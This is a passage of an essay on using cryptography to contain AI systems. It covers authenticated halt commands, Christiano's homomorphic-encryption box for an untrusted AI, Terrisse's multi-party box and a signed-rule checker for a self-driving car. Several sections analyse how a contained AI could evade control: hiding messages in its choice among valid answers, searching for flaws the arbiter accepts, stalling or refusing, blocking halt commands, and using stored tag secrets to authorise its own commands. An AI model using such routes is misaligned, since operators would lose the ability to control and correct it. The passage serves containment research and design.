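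Machines can avoid assembling the key by computing on its shares. Suppose three machines hold the shares 1, 10 and 6 of the secret 5, and the shares 6, 8 and 10 of the secret 4. Each machine adds its two shares and takes the remainder after dividing by 13, which gives 7, 5 and 3. These are shares of 9, the sum of the secrets, though no machine has had access to either secret. Multiplying two secrets requires the machines to exchange messages. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications.

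Multi-party computation lets several machines compute a result together without revealing their private inputs to one another. In 1988, two groups of researchers showed that it can have information-theoretic security. An honest majority is enough if the corrupted machines only pool what they see. If they may also send false values, the basic method needs more than two thirds of the machines to be honest. In 1989, Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or lowered this to a majority by using authenticated shares and a broadcast channel, and by allowing a tiny chance of error. The machines also need private channels between them. An AI can't use more computing power to get around the need for enough honest machines, but it could take over several machines through one bug if they all run the same software.

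Splitting a key among custodians also does not strengthen the cryptosystem that uses it. If they split an RSA signing key, an attacker who can factor the public key does not need any of their shares. The encrypted AI with a kill switch has the same weakness, since an attacker who broke its encryption would not need the custodians' shares.

### Recognising a genuine command

A one-time pad doesn't stop anyone from altering a message. Suppose the AI relays the ciphertext EKBW and correctly guesses that the plaintext is HALT. Without knowing the key, it can shift each ciphertext letter by the difference between the matching letters of HALT and MOVE, then pass on the result, JYLH, which the recipient will decrypt as MOVE.

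Mark Wegman and Larry Carter solved this problem in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). The sender attaches a short tag, which the recipient checks using a shared secret. In a simple version that Wichs and Dippel describe, the secret consists of two random numbers, x and y, and the tag for a message m is

t = xm + y, keeping the remainder on division by a prime p.

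Take p = 101, x = 37 and y = 50, and let the number 4 mean "halt" and 7 mean "resume". The tag for 4 is the remainder of 37 × 4 + 50 = 198, which is 97. An attacker who sees the 4 and the 97 knows that 4x + y leaves 97, but every value of x is still possible, with one matching y. The right tag for 7 is 97 + 3x, which takes each of the 101 possible values once as x varies. Every tag is therefore equally likely to be right, and

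Pr[one forgery succeeds] = 1/p.

With p close to 2¹²⁸, the chance of a successful forgery is about 3×10⁻³⁹. It can't be zero, because an attacker might guess the tag. Wegman and Carter therefore overstate the protection very slightly when they write that an enemy with infinite computing resources "cannot forge or modify a message without detection".

The same pair of secrets can't protect two different messages. If the sender also tagged the message 7, the attacker would see the tag 6 and have two equations. Subtracting them gives 3x = 6 − 97, whose only solution is x = 37.

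Bernstein (2003), in *Protecting Communications Against Forgery*, describes a version that handles long messages and reuses half of the secret. It splits the message into d blocks of 128 bits and calculates

t = m₁x + m₂x² + … + m_d xᵈ + y

in a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements. A forged message and tag can be right for at most d values of x, because an equation of degree d has no more than d solutions. The chance of success is therefore at most d/2¹²⁸. For a million blocks, or 16 megabytes, this is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁸. A forger who sent a billion attempts a second for a million years would still have less than one chance in eight billion of fooling the recipient even once.

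The sender can keep the same x for every message but needs a new y each time, so n messages take 128(n + 1) secret bits. Each message also carries a number, so the recipient can reject an old command that somebody sends again. The scheme doesn't guarantee delivery, so an AI that controls the connection can still block a command to halt.

Anyone who can check a one-time tag can also create one, as Bernstein points out. If the robot arm that obeys only authorised commands uses these tags, it has to store the secrets used to make them, so an AI that can read the arm's memory can authorise its own commands. With a signature scheme, the arm would store a public key instead, and it would do no harm if the AI read it.

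### What containment could afford

No public-key system can be information-theoretically secure. A key pair comes from running a program on random bits. An attacker with unlimited computation can run the same program on every possible string of random bits until it produces the published key, and then use the private key that comes with it. To forge a signature, the attacker can try every possible signature until one passes verification with the public key. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, therefore defined public-key systems by how much computation it takes to find the private key.

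Every pair of people or machines must therefore share its own secret in advance. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 users, and Diffie and Hellman thought it unrealistic to arrange keys for every pair in advance, whatever the cipher. But an operator who controls five machines in one building needs only five sets of secrets and can deliver them by hand.

Diffie and Hellman also thought one-time pads impractical for most uses because they need so much key material, but storage has become much cheaper since 1976. The table shows how much secret material some containment tasks would need.

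| Task | Secret material |
|---|---|
| Authenticate one command a minute for ten years | 84 megabytes |
| Split a 256-bit key among five custodians | 32 bytes for each custodian |
| Encrypt a gigabyte of messages between operators | 1 gigabyte |
| Encrypt a one-terabyte stored copy of an AI | 1 terabyte |

Authenticating commands looks like the best use of this kind of protection. Ten years of secret numbers would fit on a cheap memory stick, and the operators would only need to keep the AI away from two copies. To check whether anyone has altered a monitoring program, they could also use a tag made with secret numbers instead of a public SHA-256 fingerprint. An attacker with unlimited computation could find a different program with the same fingerprint, but it couldn't reliably match a tag made with numbers it had never seen.

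Operators can encrypt a stored copy of an AI with a one-time pad and keep the pad and the encrypted copy in different places. The pad is as large as the AI, so for a terabyte AI they have to guard a terabyte of key. But a thief who takes only the pad or only the encrypted copy has random noise, and no future computer or algorithm could recover the AI from it. The operators have to bring the two together to run the AI, so this suits a backup much better than a system in daily use.

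Other tasks need more than a one-time pad. A company that sends signed software to millions of customers can't share a separate secret with each one in person. A pad also doesn't let an untrusted computer run a whole AI on encrypted data, which Christiano's box requires.

Quantum key distribution can reduce the amount of key that people have to carry. Two parties exchange faint light signals that an eavesdropper can't measure without disturbing, and use the results to produce new shared key. They must also check that they are talking to each other. According to *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography*, the standard way to do this is with Wegman and Carter's tags, so the parties still need a short shared secret to begin. The light sources and detectors can also have flaws that the security proof doesn't cover.

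### Problems that no program can solve

Zhang's proposal, to base cryptography on problems that no program can solve, relies on the fact that an AI is itself a program. Besides the halting problem, Zhang discusses three other results:

- No program can decide, for every equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. This was the tenth on a list of problems that David Hilbert published in 1900.
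- No program can calculate, for every string of symbols, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity.
- Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some statements impossible to prove or disprove.

One could try to build a cryptographic safeguard on Hilbert's tenth problem by publishing an equation and keeping its solution as the secret key. Such equations can be very hard to solve. For decades nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 had an integer solution, until Andrew Booker found one in 2019 consisting of three 16-digit numbers.

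Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable because, when a search has found no solution to an equation, there is no general way to tell whether one exists. The equation in a lock of this kind always has a solution, because the lock's owner built it around one. An attacker who tries all the whole numbers in order of size will therefore eventually find a solution. If the attacker also knows that the key has 256 bits, the search must end within 2²⁵⁶ tries. Locks based on the halting problem have the same limitation, since an attacker who knows that a program will stop within a billion steps can run it until it stops.

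The theorems, Zhang writes, "do not make every individual instance unsolvable." Gödel's theorem is even harder to use. If the key is a proof of some statement, the owner must have that proof, so an unprovable statement cannot be used.

Zhang's example cipher relies on a decidable problem. Alice and Bob share a random secret s of n bits. To encrypt one bit, Alice picks a public random string r of the same length and counts the positions where s and r both contain a 1. She flips her message bit if the count is odd and leaves it unchanged if the count is even. For example, if s is 1011 and r is 0110, the count is one, so she flips the bit. She then sends the resulting bit, along with r and the output of some quadratic equations applied to s. Zhang assumes that nobody can feasibly work back from that output to s, and notes that the finite version of the problem "is decidable".

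With n secret bits, this cipher hides one bit from attackers with limited computation, while a one-time pad hides n bits from everyone. Bob already has s, so he doesn't need the output of the equations. If Alice left it out and never used an all-zero string r, the message bit would have perfect secrecy. Including the output lets an attacker check guesses for s.

Basing a cipher on an uncomputable problem can't give it perfect secrecy if its key is shorter than its messages, and it can't make public-key encryption secure against unlimited computation. The recipient has to be able to decrypt in a finite time with a finite key, so an attacker with unlimited computation can follow the same procedure with every key. Shannon's proof therefore applies whatever problem the designer chose.

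The most promising of Zhang's suggestions concerns a limited form of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a set number of steps. A computer can calculate it by running every short program for that many steps, though this may take an enormous amount of time. In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if calculating it is hard on average, in a precise sense. Cryptographers could therefore study one natural problem to learn whether one-way functions exist. But nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and an AI might discover a fast way to solve it.

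## Running an AI inside encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes running an AI on a computer that handles only encrypted data, so that even the computer can't read the AI it runs. Disconnecting an ordinary computer from the network doesn't fully isolate it, because every computation gives off heat and radio waves, and nobody knows what a superintelligence could do by controlling them.

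Christiano imagined operators who have an AI called Hal that they don't trust, and who want Hal to design an AI that they can trust. They would proceed as follows:

1. They create a public and a private key, and keep the private key well away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's program and any information about the world that Hal needs.
3. The computer runs the encrypted program for a fixed time. Everything Hal works out, including its answer, stays encrypted.
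4. They destroy Hal.
5. The computer runs a checking program, the arbiter, on the encrypted answer. This produces an encrypted yes or no, and the operators decrypt that single bit.
6. After a no, they decrypt nothing else. After a yes, the computer runs the new AI, still encrypted, and they decrypt only the message it produces.

The operators could also use the box for any question whose answer a program can check, such as the factors of a large number.

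If the encryption is secure, Hal can't have any effect that an observer could feasibly detect, such as making the computer send out an unusual radio signal. A detectable effect would let the observer tell Hal's encrypted program from a harmless encrypted program of the same length. Secure encryption, by definition, makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted messages of the same length apart, even for someone who chose both messages.

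### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) explains this kind of encryption, then new, with a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the operator picks a small number, called the noise, that is odd for a 1 and even for a 0, and adds a random multiple of 101 to it.

| Bit | Noise | Multiple of 101 | Encrypted bit |
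|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 707 | 710 |
| 1 | 5 | 909 | 914 |

To decrypt, the operator finds the nearest multiple of 101. If the distance to it is odd, the bit is 1.

A computer that doesn't know the key can still add and multiply the encrypted bits. Adding gives 1 only if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The sum of 710 and 914 is 1,624, which is 8 more than a multiple of 101, so it decrypts to 0. Multiplying gives 1 only if both bits are 1. The product is 648,940, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101, so it decrypts to 1. With these two operations and a constant 1, a computer can run any program.

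The noise protects the key. Without it, the encrypted bits would be 707 and 909, and anyone could recover the key, 101, by finding their largest common factor. Nobody has published a fast way to find the key when the numbers are noisy and thousands of digits long.

But the noise grows with every operation, and fastest with multiplication. If the computer multiplies 648,940 by 914, the noise becomes 15 × 5 = 75. The product is now closer to the next multiple of 101, which is 26 away, so it decrypts to 0 instead of 1. A longer key leaves more room for noise. With Gentry's example settings for 128 bits of security, the noise starts at 128 bits and the key has 16,384, which is enough to multiply about 128 encrypted bits together, far fewer than an AI needs.

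Decrypting a bit removes its noise, but the computer can't have the key. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to give the computer an encrypted copy of the key. The computer then runs the decryption procedure under encryption, as it would any other program. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, whose noise depends only on how complicated the decryption procedure is.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a second one that contains the first box's key, unlocks it there and continues with the second box's gloves.

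Bootstrapping works only if the computer can finish the decryption procedure, plus one more operation, before the new noise gets too large. The scheme above narrowly fails to meet this requirement because dividing by the key takes too many multiplications. Gentry and his colleagues solved this by publishing a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to 1 divided by the key, plus or minus an even number. Decryption then becomes a short sum, but the scheme's security also depends on nobody finding out which numbers to add.

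Encrypting a key under itself requires the further assumption that doing so is safe. Gentry knew of no attack that exploited the practice, but found it hard to prove that there wasn't one. Operators can avoid the assumption by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, if they decide in advance how long the chain must be. Christiano's operators could do this, since they run Hal for a fixed time.

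### What the AI would have to achieve

An attacker usually has an encrypted message and wants to know what it says. Hal is in the opposite position, because Hal is what has been encrypted and has only the unencrypted values. For example, where the computer stores the encrypted value 710, Hal has only the 1 that it represents.

More computing power wouldn't help Hal find the key. Hal's computation gives the same result whichever key the operators use to encrypt it, so Hal's thoughts contain no information about the key unless the operators supply some. Christiano warned that a computer using the private key may leak traces of it as radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might recover the key from detailed sensor recordings. The operators would have to keep such recordings out of Hal's data.

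One commenter suggested that Hal could use the public key to search for data that would form a recognisable pattern when encrypted. Christiano replied that the encryption is randomised. Even if Hal knows that a bit is 1, it can't tell whether the computer has stored 710, 914 or some other number, so it can't choose its thoughts to produce a pattern in the encrypted data.

Another commenter suggested that Hal might send Morse code by pausing. Christiano answered that an encrypted program can't pause, because the computer performs the same additions and multiplications whatever the program is computing. If the program contains the instruction "if x is 1, do A, otherwise do B", the computer computes both and combines them as xA + (1 − x)B. Gentry points out that even a search has to process every item, since skipping half the data would reveal that it was irrelevant.

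Any attempt to crack the cipher therefore has to come from outside the box, perhaps from a thief or another AI that has stolen the encrypted program. Hal could try to make itself as easy as possible to detect, but the definition of security already covers the worst possible choice of message.

An AI trained on an ordinary computer might influence its developers or tamper with the encryption software before its operators encrypted it. *FHE can't save us* therefore considers a scheme that encrypts the training too.

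When a commenter asked how Christiano could be sure the AI wouldn't be a quantum one, he replied that he would be running it on an ordinary computer. Hal might know Shor's algorithm, but it would have no quantum computer to run it on, and the time needed to simulate one on ordinary hardware grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A thief with a quantum computer wouldn't have this problem. Christiano believed Gentry's original scheme would resist quantum attacks too, but Biasse and Song later found an attack that breaks it, at least with its standard choice of lattices.

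### The lattices behind practical schemes

Newer schemes are much faster than Gentry's, and most use structured lattices. They usually hide data in polynomials with thousands of terms, and designers make the polynomials longer to increase security. Anthropic's 2026 quantum algorithm gains most when designers add security this way. It still needs a large quantum computer, so Hal couldn't run it, but it threatens stolen copies of an encrypted AI.

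Homomorphic encryption is also more vulnerable than key exchange to better attacks on lattice problems. The noise grows during computation, so it has to start out tiny compared with the numbers it is added to, and smaller noise makes the secret easier to find.

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors (Smart, 2024, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*). According to Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, it would have broken essentially all homomorphic encryption based on lattices, but would only have come closer to an attack on the new key-exchange and signature standards. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake that means the algorithm doesn't work.

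CIRG thinks the evidence of security is now stronger for unstructured lattices. Designers can build homomorphic encryption from them, but this makes an already slow method slower.

Christiano accepted that the encryption might fail, but wrote that in that case "we lost nothing except a small amount of time". This is true if the operators would have run Hal anyway, but if they run it only because they trust the encryption, they could lose everything if it fails. Several commenters thought the safest choice was not to run such an AI at all.

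### The slowdown

In 2010, Christiano guessed that each operation of a modern processor would take about 300 homomorphic operations, and that a program would run a couple of billion times slower even on special hardware. He thought determined researchers might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 100. *FHE can't save us* estimates a slowdown factor between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

| Slowdown | Time to do one minute of ordinary computing |
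|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.9 years |
| 2 billion times | 3,800 years |

None of these figures comes from running a whole AI under encryption. *FHE can't save us* also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally. That is a slowdown of billions of times, well outside the post's own range. Its formula for running time is also too pessimistic, because it doubles the work with each additional step that depends on the previous one. At that rate, no computer could finish a program with a few hundred such steps in sequence. Bootstrapping avoids this doubling, and Gentry's definition of an efficient scheme requires the work to grow only in proportion to the number of operations.

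Encryption slows some programs more than others. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that an ordinary program looks up one memory location at a time. Encryption hides which one, so the computer has to go through all of them, and with 500 megabytes of memory each lookup could take 500 million times as much work. Simple neural networks mostly avoid this problem because they use all their stored numbers in a fixed order. Many current models save work by using only some of their stored numbers for each word, and they would lose that saving under encryption.

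*FHE can't save us* suggests that special chips and better algorithms might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of 10 to 100, but that probably no company would pay even ten times as much to train an AI. To protect the models and data on their servers, companies already prefer trusted hardware, a cheaper method that seals off part of a chip from the rest of the machine. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026) report that production systems mainly rely on it, even though it can leak information and users have to trust the manufacturer.

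The slowdown also weakens the standing objection, because that objection assumes the AI has vast computing power. If the operators ran Hal in a data centre with 100,000 chips and encryption made everything a million times slower, Hal would have the equivalent of a tenth of a chip. Hal would find it hard to do anything dangerous or useful with so little computing power.

### The answer that gets out

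The operators run Hal because they want an answer, so they have to decrypt something. If the question has only one correct answer, Hal can't choose what they read. If 1,024 different answers would pass the check, Hal can send a 10-bit message by choosing among them. A long mathematical proof can be written in an enormous number of ways, so it could carry a much longer message. The operators could instead decrypt only the arbiter's "yes" and learn that the theorem has a proof without reading it.

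Hal can also refuse to answer. A commenter compared Hal to an inventor whom a dictator has locked in a dungeon and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor would stall, show impressive prototypes and ask for more resources. Hal can't do most of this, because the operators see nothing until the end and then destroy Hal. But if the arbiter's bit is no, the operators can't tell whether Hal failed or refused.

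Christiano agreed with his critics that the weakest part of his plan was the check, which has to recognise a safe AI. Computing power would help Hal get past this check without breaking any encryption. Suppose the arbiter wrongly accepts one dangerous design in a trillion. If Hal knows how the arbiter works, it can run its own copy on one design after another until it finds a dangerous one that passes. The arbiter can reject some good designs with little harm, but Hal could search for any bad design it would accept.

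One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn how to check whether a finished AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence was safe before they learned to build a safe one. The proof methods this commenter had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while an AI improved itself, but couldn't establish afterwards that an AI had been built with such intentions. Another commenter drew an analogy to spacesuits for horses, which nobody made because people had electric rovers by the time they could reach the Moon.

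Christiano's side replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People might write equations whose every solution describes a safe AI, without knowing how to solve them. If Hal supplied a solution, a simple program could test it. This reply is convincing for mathematics, where programs such as Lean already check proofs. But nobody has written such equations for a safe AI, and one commenter said that choosing the axioms would be the problem even with human experts he trusted.

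Another suggestion was to use several arbiters. If two arbiters each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 25% chance that Hal can fool both. A sceptic answered that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent.

Some commenters thought Hal could influence people without sending a message. It might create humanlike minds inside the box, and the operators might guess that those minds would die when they switched the computer off. Christiano thought running Hal in the box was no worse in this respect than having its code exist. Another commenter disagreed, saying the threat would feel more real once Hal was running.

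### Who holds the key

Anyone with the private key can decrypt everything Hal produced. If the arbiter rejected an answer, an operator might decrypt it anyway out of curiosity. Christiano hoped to prevent this by destroying the original key and leaving a limited one that could decrypt only an answer the arbiter had approved. In 2010 he thought this was probably impossible on an ordinary computer.

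In a later comment, Christiano added that researchers had since made credible proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable while it still works. With it, operators could hide the private key inside a program that runs the check and decrypts only an answer that passes. Christiano expected this to be even less competitive with ordinary computing. He also wrote that the cryptography in his post was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

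*FHE can't save us* objects that whoever controls the keys and the check decides whether to release a superintelligence, and suggests that this concentration of power might be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. It proposes dividing the key among representatives of different countries or institutions. This would stop one curious or ambitious person from releasing the AI, but enough of the representatives could still agree to release it.

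### Terrisse's box

In December 2023, Terrisse, another LessWrong writer, announced a plan for a box whose security wouldn't depend on any hardness assumption. It would use a homomorphic scheme by Min Liang that was supposed to have perfect secrecy. The scheme encrypts qubits, so the operators would need a quantum computer big enough to run the AI. Terrisse gave the finished box about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence, because real machines can leak information in ways a proof doesn't cover.

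About four months later, Terrisse reported a flaw in Liang's scheme in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024). One basic quantum operation flips a second bit if the first bit is 1, and otherwise does nothing. In Liang's scheme, the encrypted data changed only when the real data changed, so someone running the computer could apply this operation, check whether the encrypted data had changed, and learn the first bit. Terrisse found a repair that covers some operations, but not enough to run every program.

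Mathematicians had already proved that no efficient scheme of this kind can exist. Suppose a computer holds a list of 1,024 random bits, and an operator sends it an encrypted position to get back the bit stored there. With perfect secrecy, the encrypted request could equally well stand for any position, each under a different key. Anyone with the reply could decrypt it with each of those keys and read the whole list. The reply must therefore be at least 1,024 bits long, even though the operator wanted only one bit. Each bit added to the position doubles the size of the list it can address, and so doubles the minimum length of the reply.

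*Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) traces the impossibility for ordinary computers to results about requests like this one. The impossibility also applies to quantum computers. Yu, Perez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014), in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption*, proved that a perfectly secret scheme that always gives the right result requires exponentially more work. Lai and Chung (2017), in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, found that the work is still exponential even if the scheme may leak a tiny amount of information.

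In July 2026, Terrisse gave up on quantum computers. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes splitting the AI's program into shares and running it on at least three separate computers, using multi-party computation from the 1980s. Each computer holds only random-looking numbers, so the AI can't affect any individual computer. The impossibility proofs don't apply, because they concern a single computer that holds all the encrypted data. Two computers wouldn't be enough because they can't multiply secret bits with perfect privacy.

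Terrisse tested the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. The protected game ran at about one step a second, only three times slower than without the protection. But all the shares were in one computer's memory, so this figure leaves out the time separate computers would spend exchanging messages. An AI would also be a harder test because it mostly multiplies numbers, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the ordinary way takes 1,024 single-bit multiplications, plus additions.

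The three computers have to exchange messages after each layer of multiplications. For a program with a million layers, these exchanges would add about 3 seconds at the speed of light if the computers were a kilometre apart, and about 12 hours if they were 12,756 kilometres apart, the diameter of the Earth. Putting them close together is risky because one computer might pick up stray signals from another, and the shares from any two are enough to reconstruct the AI. Terrisse recommends keeping them at least a kilometre apart, each inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves, but says this may not be enough.

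Terrisse also worried that fast encrypted computing would help people secretly train a dangerous AI on rented computers. The multi-party method could make this easier too, since someone could rent each of the three computers from a different company, and no company would know what its computer was running.

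## What the argument means for containment design

Encrypting a whole AI is the most ambitious use of cryptography in containment. Most designs would use cryptography only to protect commands, rules and keys, and writers disagree about how much even that can achieve. Wang and colleagues think it can bind an AI of any intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people can't fully control advanced AI by any means. Others would use cryptography as one barrier among several.

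### A checker the AI can't replace

The main example in *Governable AI* is a self-driving car. The AI runs on its own computer, with no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends each command to a separate controller, where a small program checks it against rules, such as the largest safe steering angle at the current speed. If a command breaks a rule, the program substitutes a safe one or takes no action.

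A hostile AI would want to replace this checking program or its rules, so the controller loads them only if they carry valid signatures. To approve new rules, an official plugs a USB key into an offline computer that can stay switched off the rest of the time. The computer hashes the rules, and a chip in the USB key signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. The controller then recomputes the hash and checks the signature and version number. For important rules, the design can require several officials to sign. A security chip called a trusted platform module checks the controller's software each time the controller starts.

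This is a sensible design. The checker is simple enough for people to test thoroughly, and the AI can't change its result by persuasion. In tests, the controller refused to load an altered checker or rule file. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plan routes across grids. On 7×7 grids, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 100% of the time when the checker sent illegal moves back for another try. This shows that the checker can catch mistakes, but the experiment didn't test it against a model attempting forgery.

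The claim that only exhaustive search remains does not hold for the design's signature schemes. Wang and colleagues calculate 6×10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit symmetric key, but signatures protect the rules, and the schemes they suggest are RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519. The last two use elliptic curves, usually of 256 bits. Published attacks on all three take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The hypothetical computers in Wang and colleagues' calculation could perform that many in 3.5 billion years, which is still far too long for an attacker but shorter than 6×10⁴⁷ years by a factor of about 10³⁸. A large quantum computer could break all three schemes with Shor's algorithm.

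The unconfirmed reports about 256-bit curves add to the doubt. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the conflicting advice that followed the government's warning. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the announcements. If Prince is right, the warning covers every signature scheme that *Governable AI* suggests.

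Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that the AI can't change the rules. One of its axioms is that two different files never have the same hash. This can't be true, because there are more possible files than hashes, and attackers have found different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. The proof also covers only signatures made for the genuine file, so it assumes that nobody forges one. It therefore shows that the parts of the design fit together if signatures are unforgeable, but not that a superintelligence would fail to forge one.

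Operators could fix the signature problem by switching to a scheme built from hash functions, since nothing else in the design depends on factoring or elliptic curves. Two other assumptions are harder to fix: that the AI can attack only through software and networks, not hardware, and that people can write rules that make every permitted command safe. Traffic rules may come close to meeting the second assumption, but nobody has comparable rules for an AI that gives advice, writes software or designs medicines.

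### Can containment work at all?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that nobody has shown that controlling it is possible, even in principle, and that restrictions on what it can do are temporary at best. In his view, people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI, and partial safety isn't enough when the stakes include extinction.

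None of this requires the AI to break a cipher, so stronger cryptography wouldn't prevent it. Still, the argument doesn't show that operators should leave cryptography out. If every containment scheme is imperfect, that might be a reason not to run the AI at all, but it's no reason to prefer schemes without ciphers.

In an earlier paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agree that containment can't be a long-term solution. They propose a more modest use for it, which is testing AI systems while developers work on better kinds of safety, such as getting an AI to accept correction. They found that all the main products for confining a program to one part of a computer had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They class homomorphic encryption as "heavy" containment, meaning that it might hold a superintelligence but would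 be too burdensome for a company in a race with others to use.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, had already concluded that no existing mechanism was enough on its own. They proposed several layers with alarms, so that if an AI got through one layer, developers could shut it down before it got through the next. Their proposal is much closer to using cryptography as one barrier among several than to predicting certain failure.

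In a June 2026 essay, Schneier reached a similar view from ordinary computer security. He considers cryptography necessary but not sufficient, because programmers have to turn the mathematics into software that runs on an operating system, hardware and a network, all managed by people, and every step adds weaknesses. He also wrote that AI wasn't advancing cryptography. The attack on HAWK appeared eight weeks later, but his point about software still holds.

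### Failures outside the mathematics

The public record contains many cases in which a cipher was sound and the system around it failed.

In 2006 a developer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed some code that was causing warnings. The code supplied nearly all the randomness for new keys. For almost two years, Debian computers generated each type of key from only 32,768 possible starting values, so a 2,048-bit key had about 15 bits of security.

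Sony's PlayStation 3 was supposed to run only software that Sony had signed, much as the controller in *Governable AI* loads only signed rules. Sony used ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a fresh random number for each signature. In 2010 a group of hackers announced that Sony had used the same number every time. Anyone with two signatures could therefore write two equations with two unknowns, the repeated number and the private key, and solve for both.

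Even a key that never leaves its chip may not be secret. Infineon, a German chipmaker, generated RSA keys with a shortcut that left a pattern in the primes. In 2017 researchers showed that the pattern let them compute a 2,048-bit private key from its public key in roughly a hundred processor-years. A data centre with 100,000 processors could do it in about nine hours. The affected chips were in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards and in many trusted platform modules, the kind of chip Wang and colleagues rely on. This attack needs no access to the hardware, so their threat model doesn't exclude it.

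In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys, created in 2016, to forge digital passes and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage. A US government review found that the company didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Coding errors can also disable a check. In 2014 Apple fixed a repeated line of code that had made iPhones and Macs skip part of a signature check when they connected to websites.

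AI is now finding errors like these. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The weaknesses were in code for AES and for the protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins. The mathematics was sound, but the mistakes in the code would let an attacker, for example, forge certificates or decrypt messages. The model also found a flaw in a program of the kind cloud companies use to keep customers' software separate. The flaw let software running inside the program write to memory outside it, though the model couldn't turn this into a working attack.

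The same tests offer some support for layered defences. The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had exploited none of them, because other defences blocked it. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it did take full control, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which merely make an attack tedious may become much weaker against AI, while hard barriers remain important. A well-studied cipher with a long key is such a barrier.

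### How much does the cipher matter?

Suppose a containment scheme has to last ten years, and it fails if any one of five things goes wrong. The AI might find a software flaw (a 10% chance), persuade or outwit somebody (10%), obtain a key (5%), pick up a signal that leaks from the hardware (2%) or break the cipher (a chance of p). These figures are invented for illustration. If the five are independent,

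Pr[failure] = 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − p).

The last column below is for more careful operators, who have made each of the four other failures ten times less likely.

| Chance that the AI breaks the cipher | Chance that containment fails | With more careful operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 28.4% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 51.3% |

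If the cipher has a 1% chance of breaking, replacing it with an unbreakable one lowers the first group's risk only from 25.3% to 24.6%. Halving the chance of a software flaw would lower it to 21.2%. For the careful operators, the cipher accounts for about a quarter of the risk, so improving it is worth some effort. If the cipher has a 50% chance of breaking, it is the main source of risk for both groups.

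The common advice that cryptography is the strongest part of a system, and that attackers will go around it, is good for AES-256. It is much less reliable for a new public-key scheme facing an AI that is better at mathematics than the scheme's designers.

The five failures wouldn't be independent, since an AI that could break the cipher would probably be good at finding software flaws too. When any single failure is enough, the total chance of escape is somewhat lower than the table suggests, because the failures tend to happen together. When the AI has to defeat several layers, the same correlation makes escape more likely. Two barriers that each have a 10% chance of failing give a 1% chance of escape if they are independent, but as much as 10% if the same ability defeats both. Operators should therefore choose barriers that would fail for different reasons, such as a cipher and a shortage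 of hardware.

### Rules for a design

The standing objection assumes that the safeguard is secure only against attackers with limited means (premise 2) and that a superintelligence would have far more computation or far better algorithms (premise 3). It then concludes that containment shouldn't rely on the safeguard because the AI could break it (the step from 4 to 5). Each rule in the table weakens one of the two premises or this inference.

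| Rule | What it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use 256-bit symmetric keys | Premise 3, more computation | Slightly slower encryption |
| Limit the AI's hardware | Premise 3, more computation | The AI gets less useful work done |
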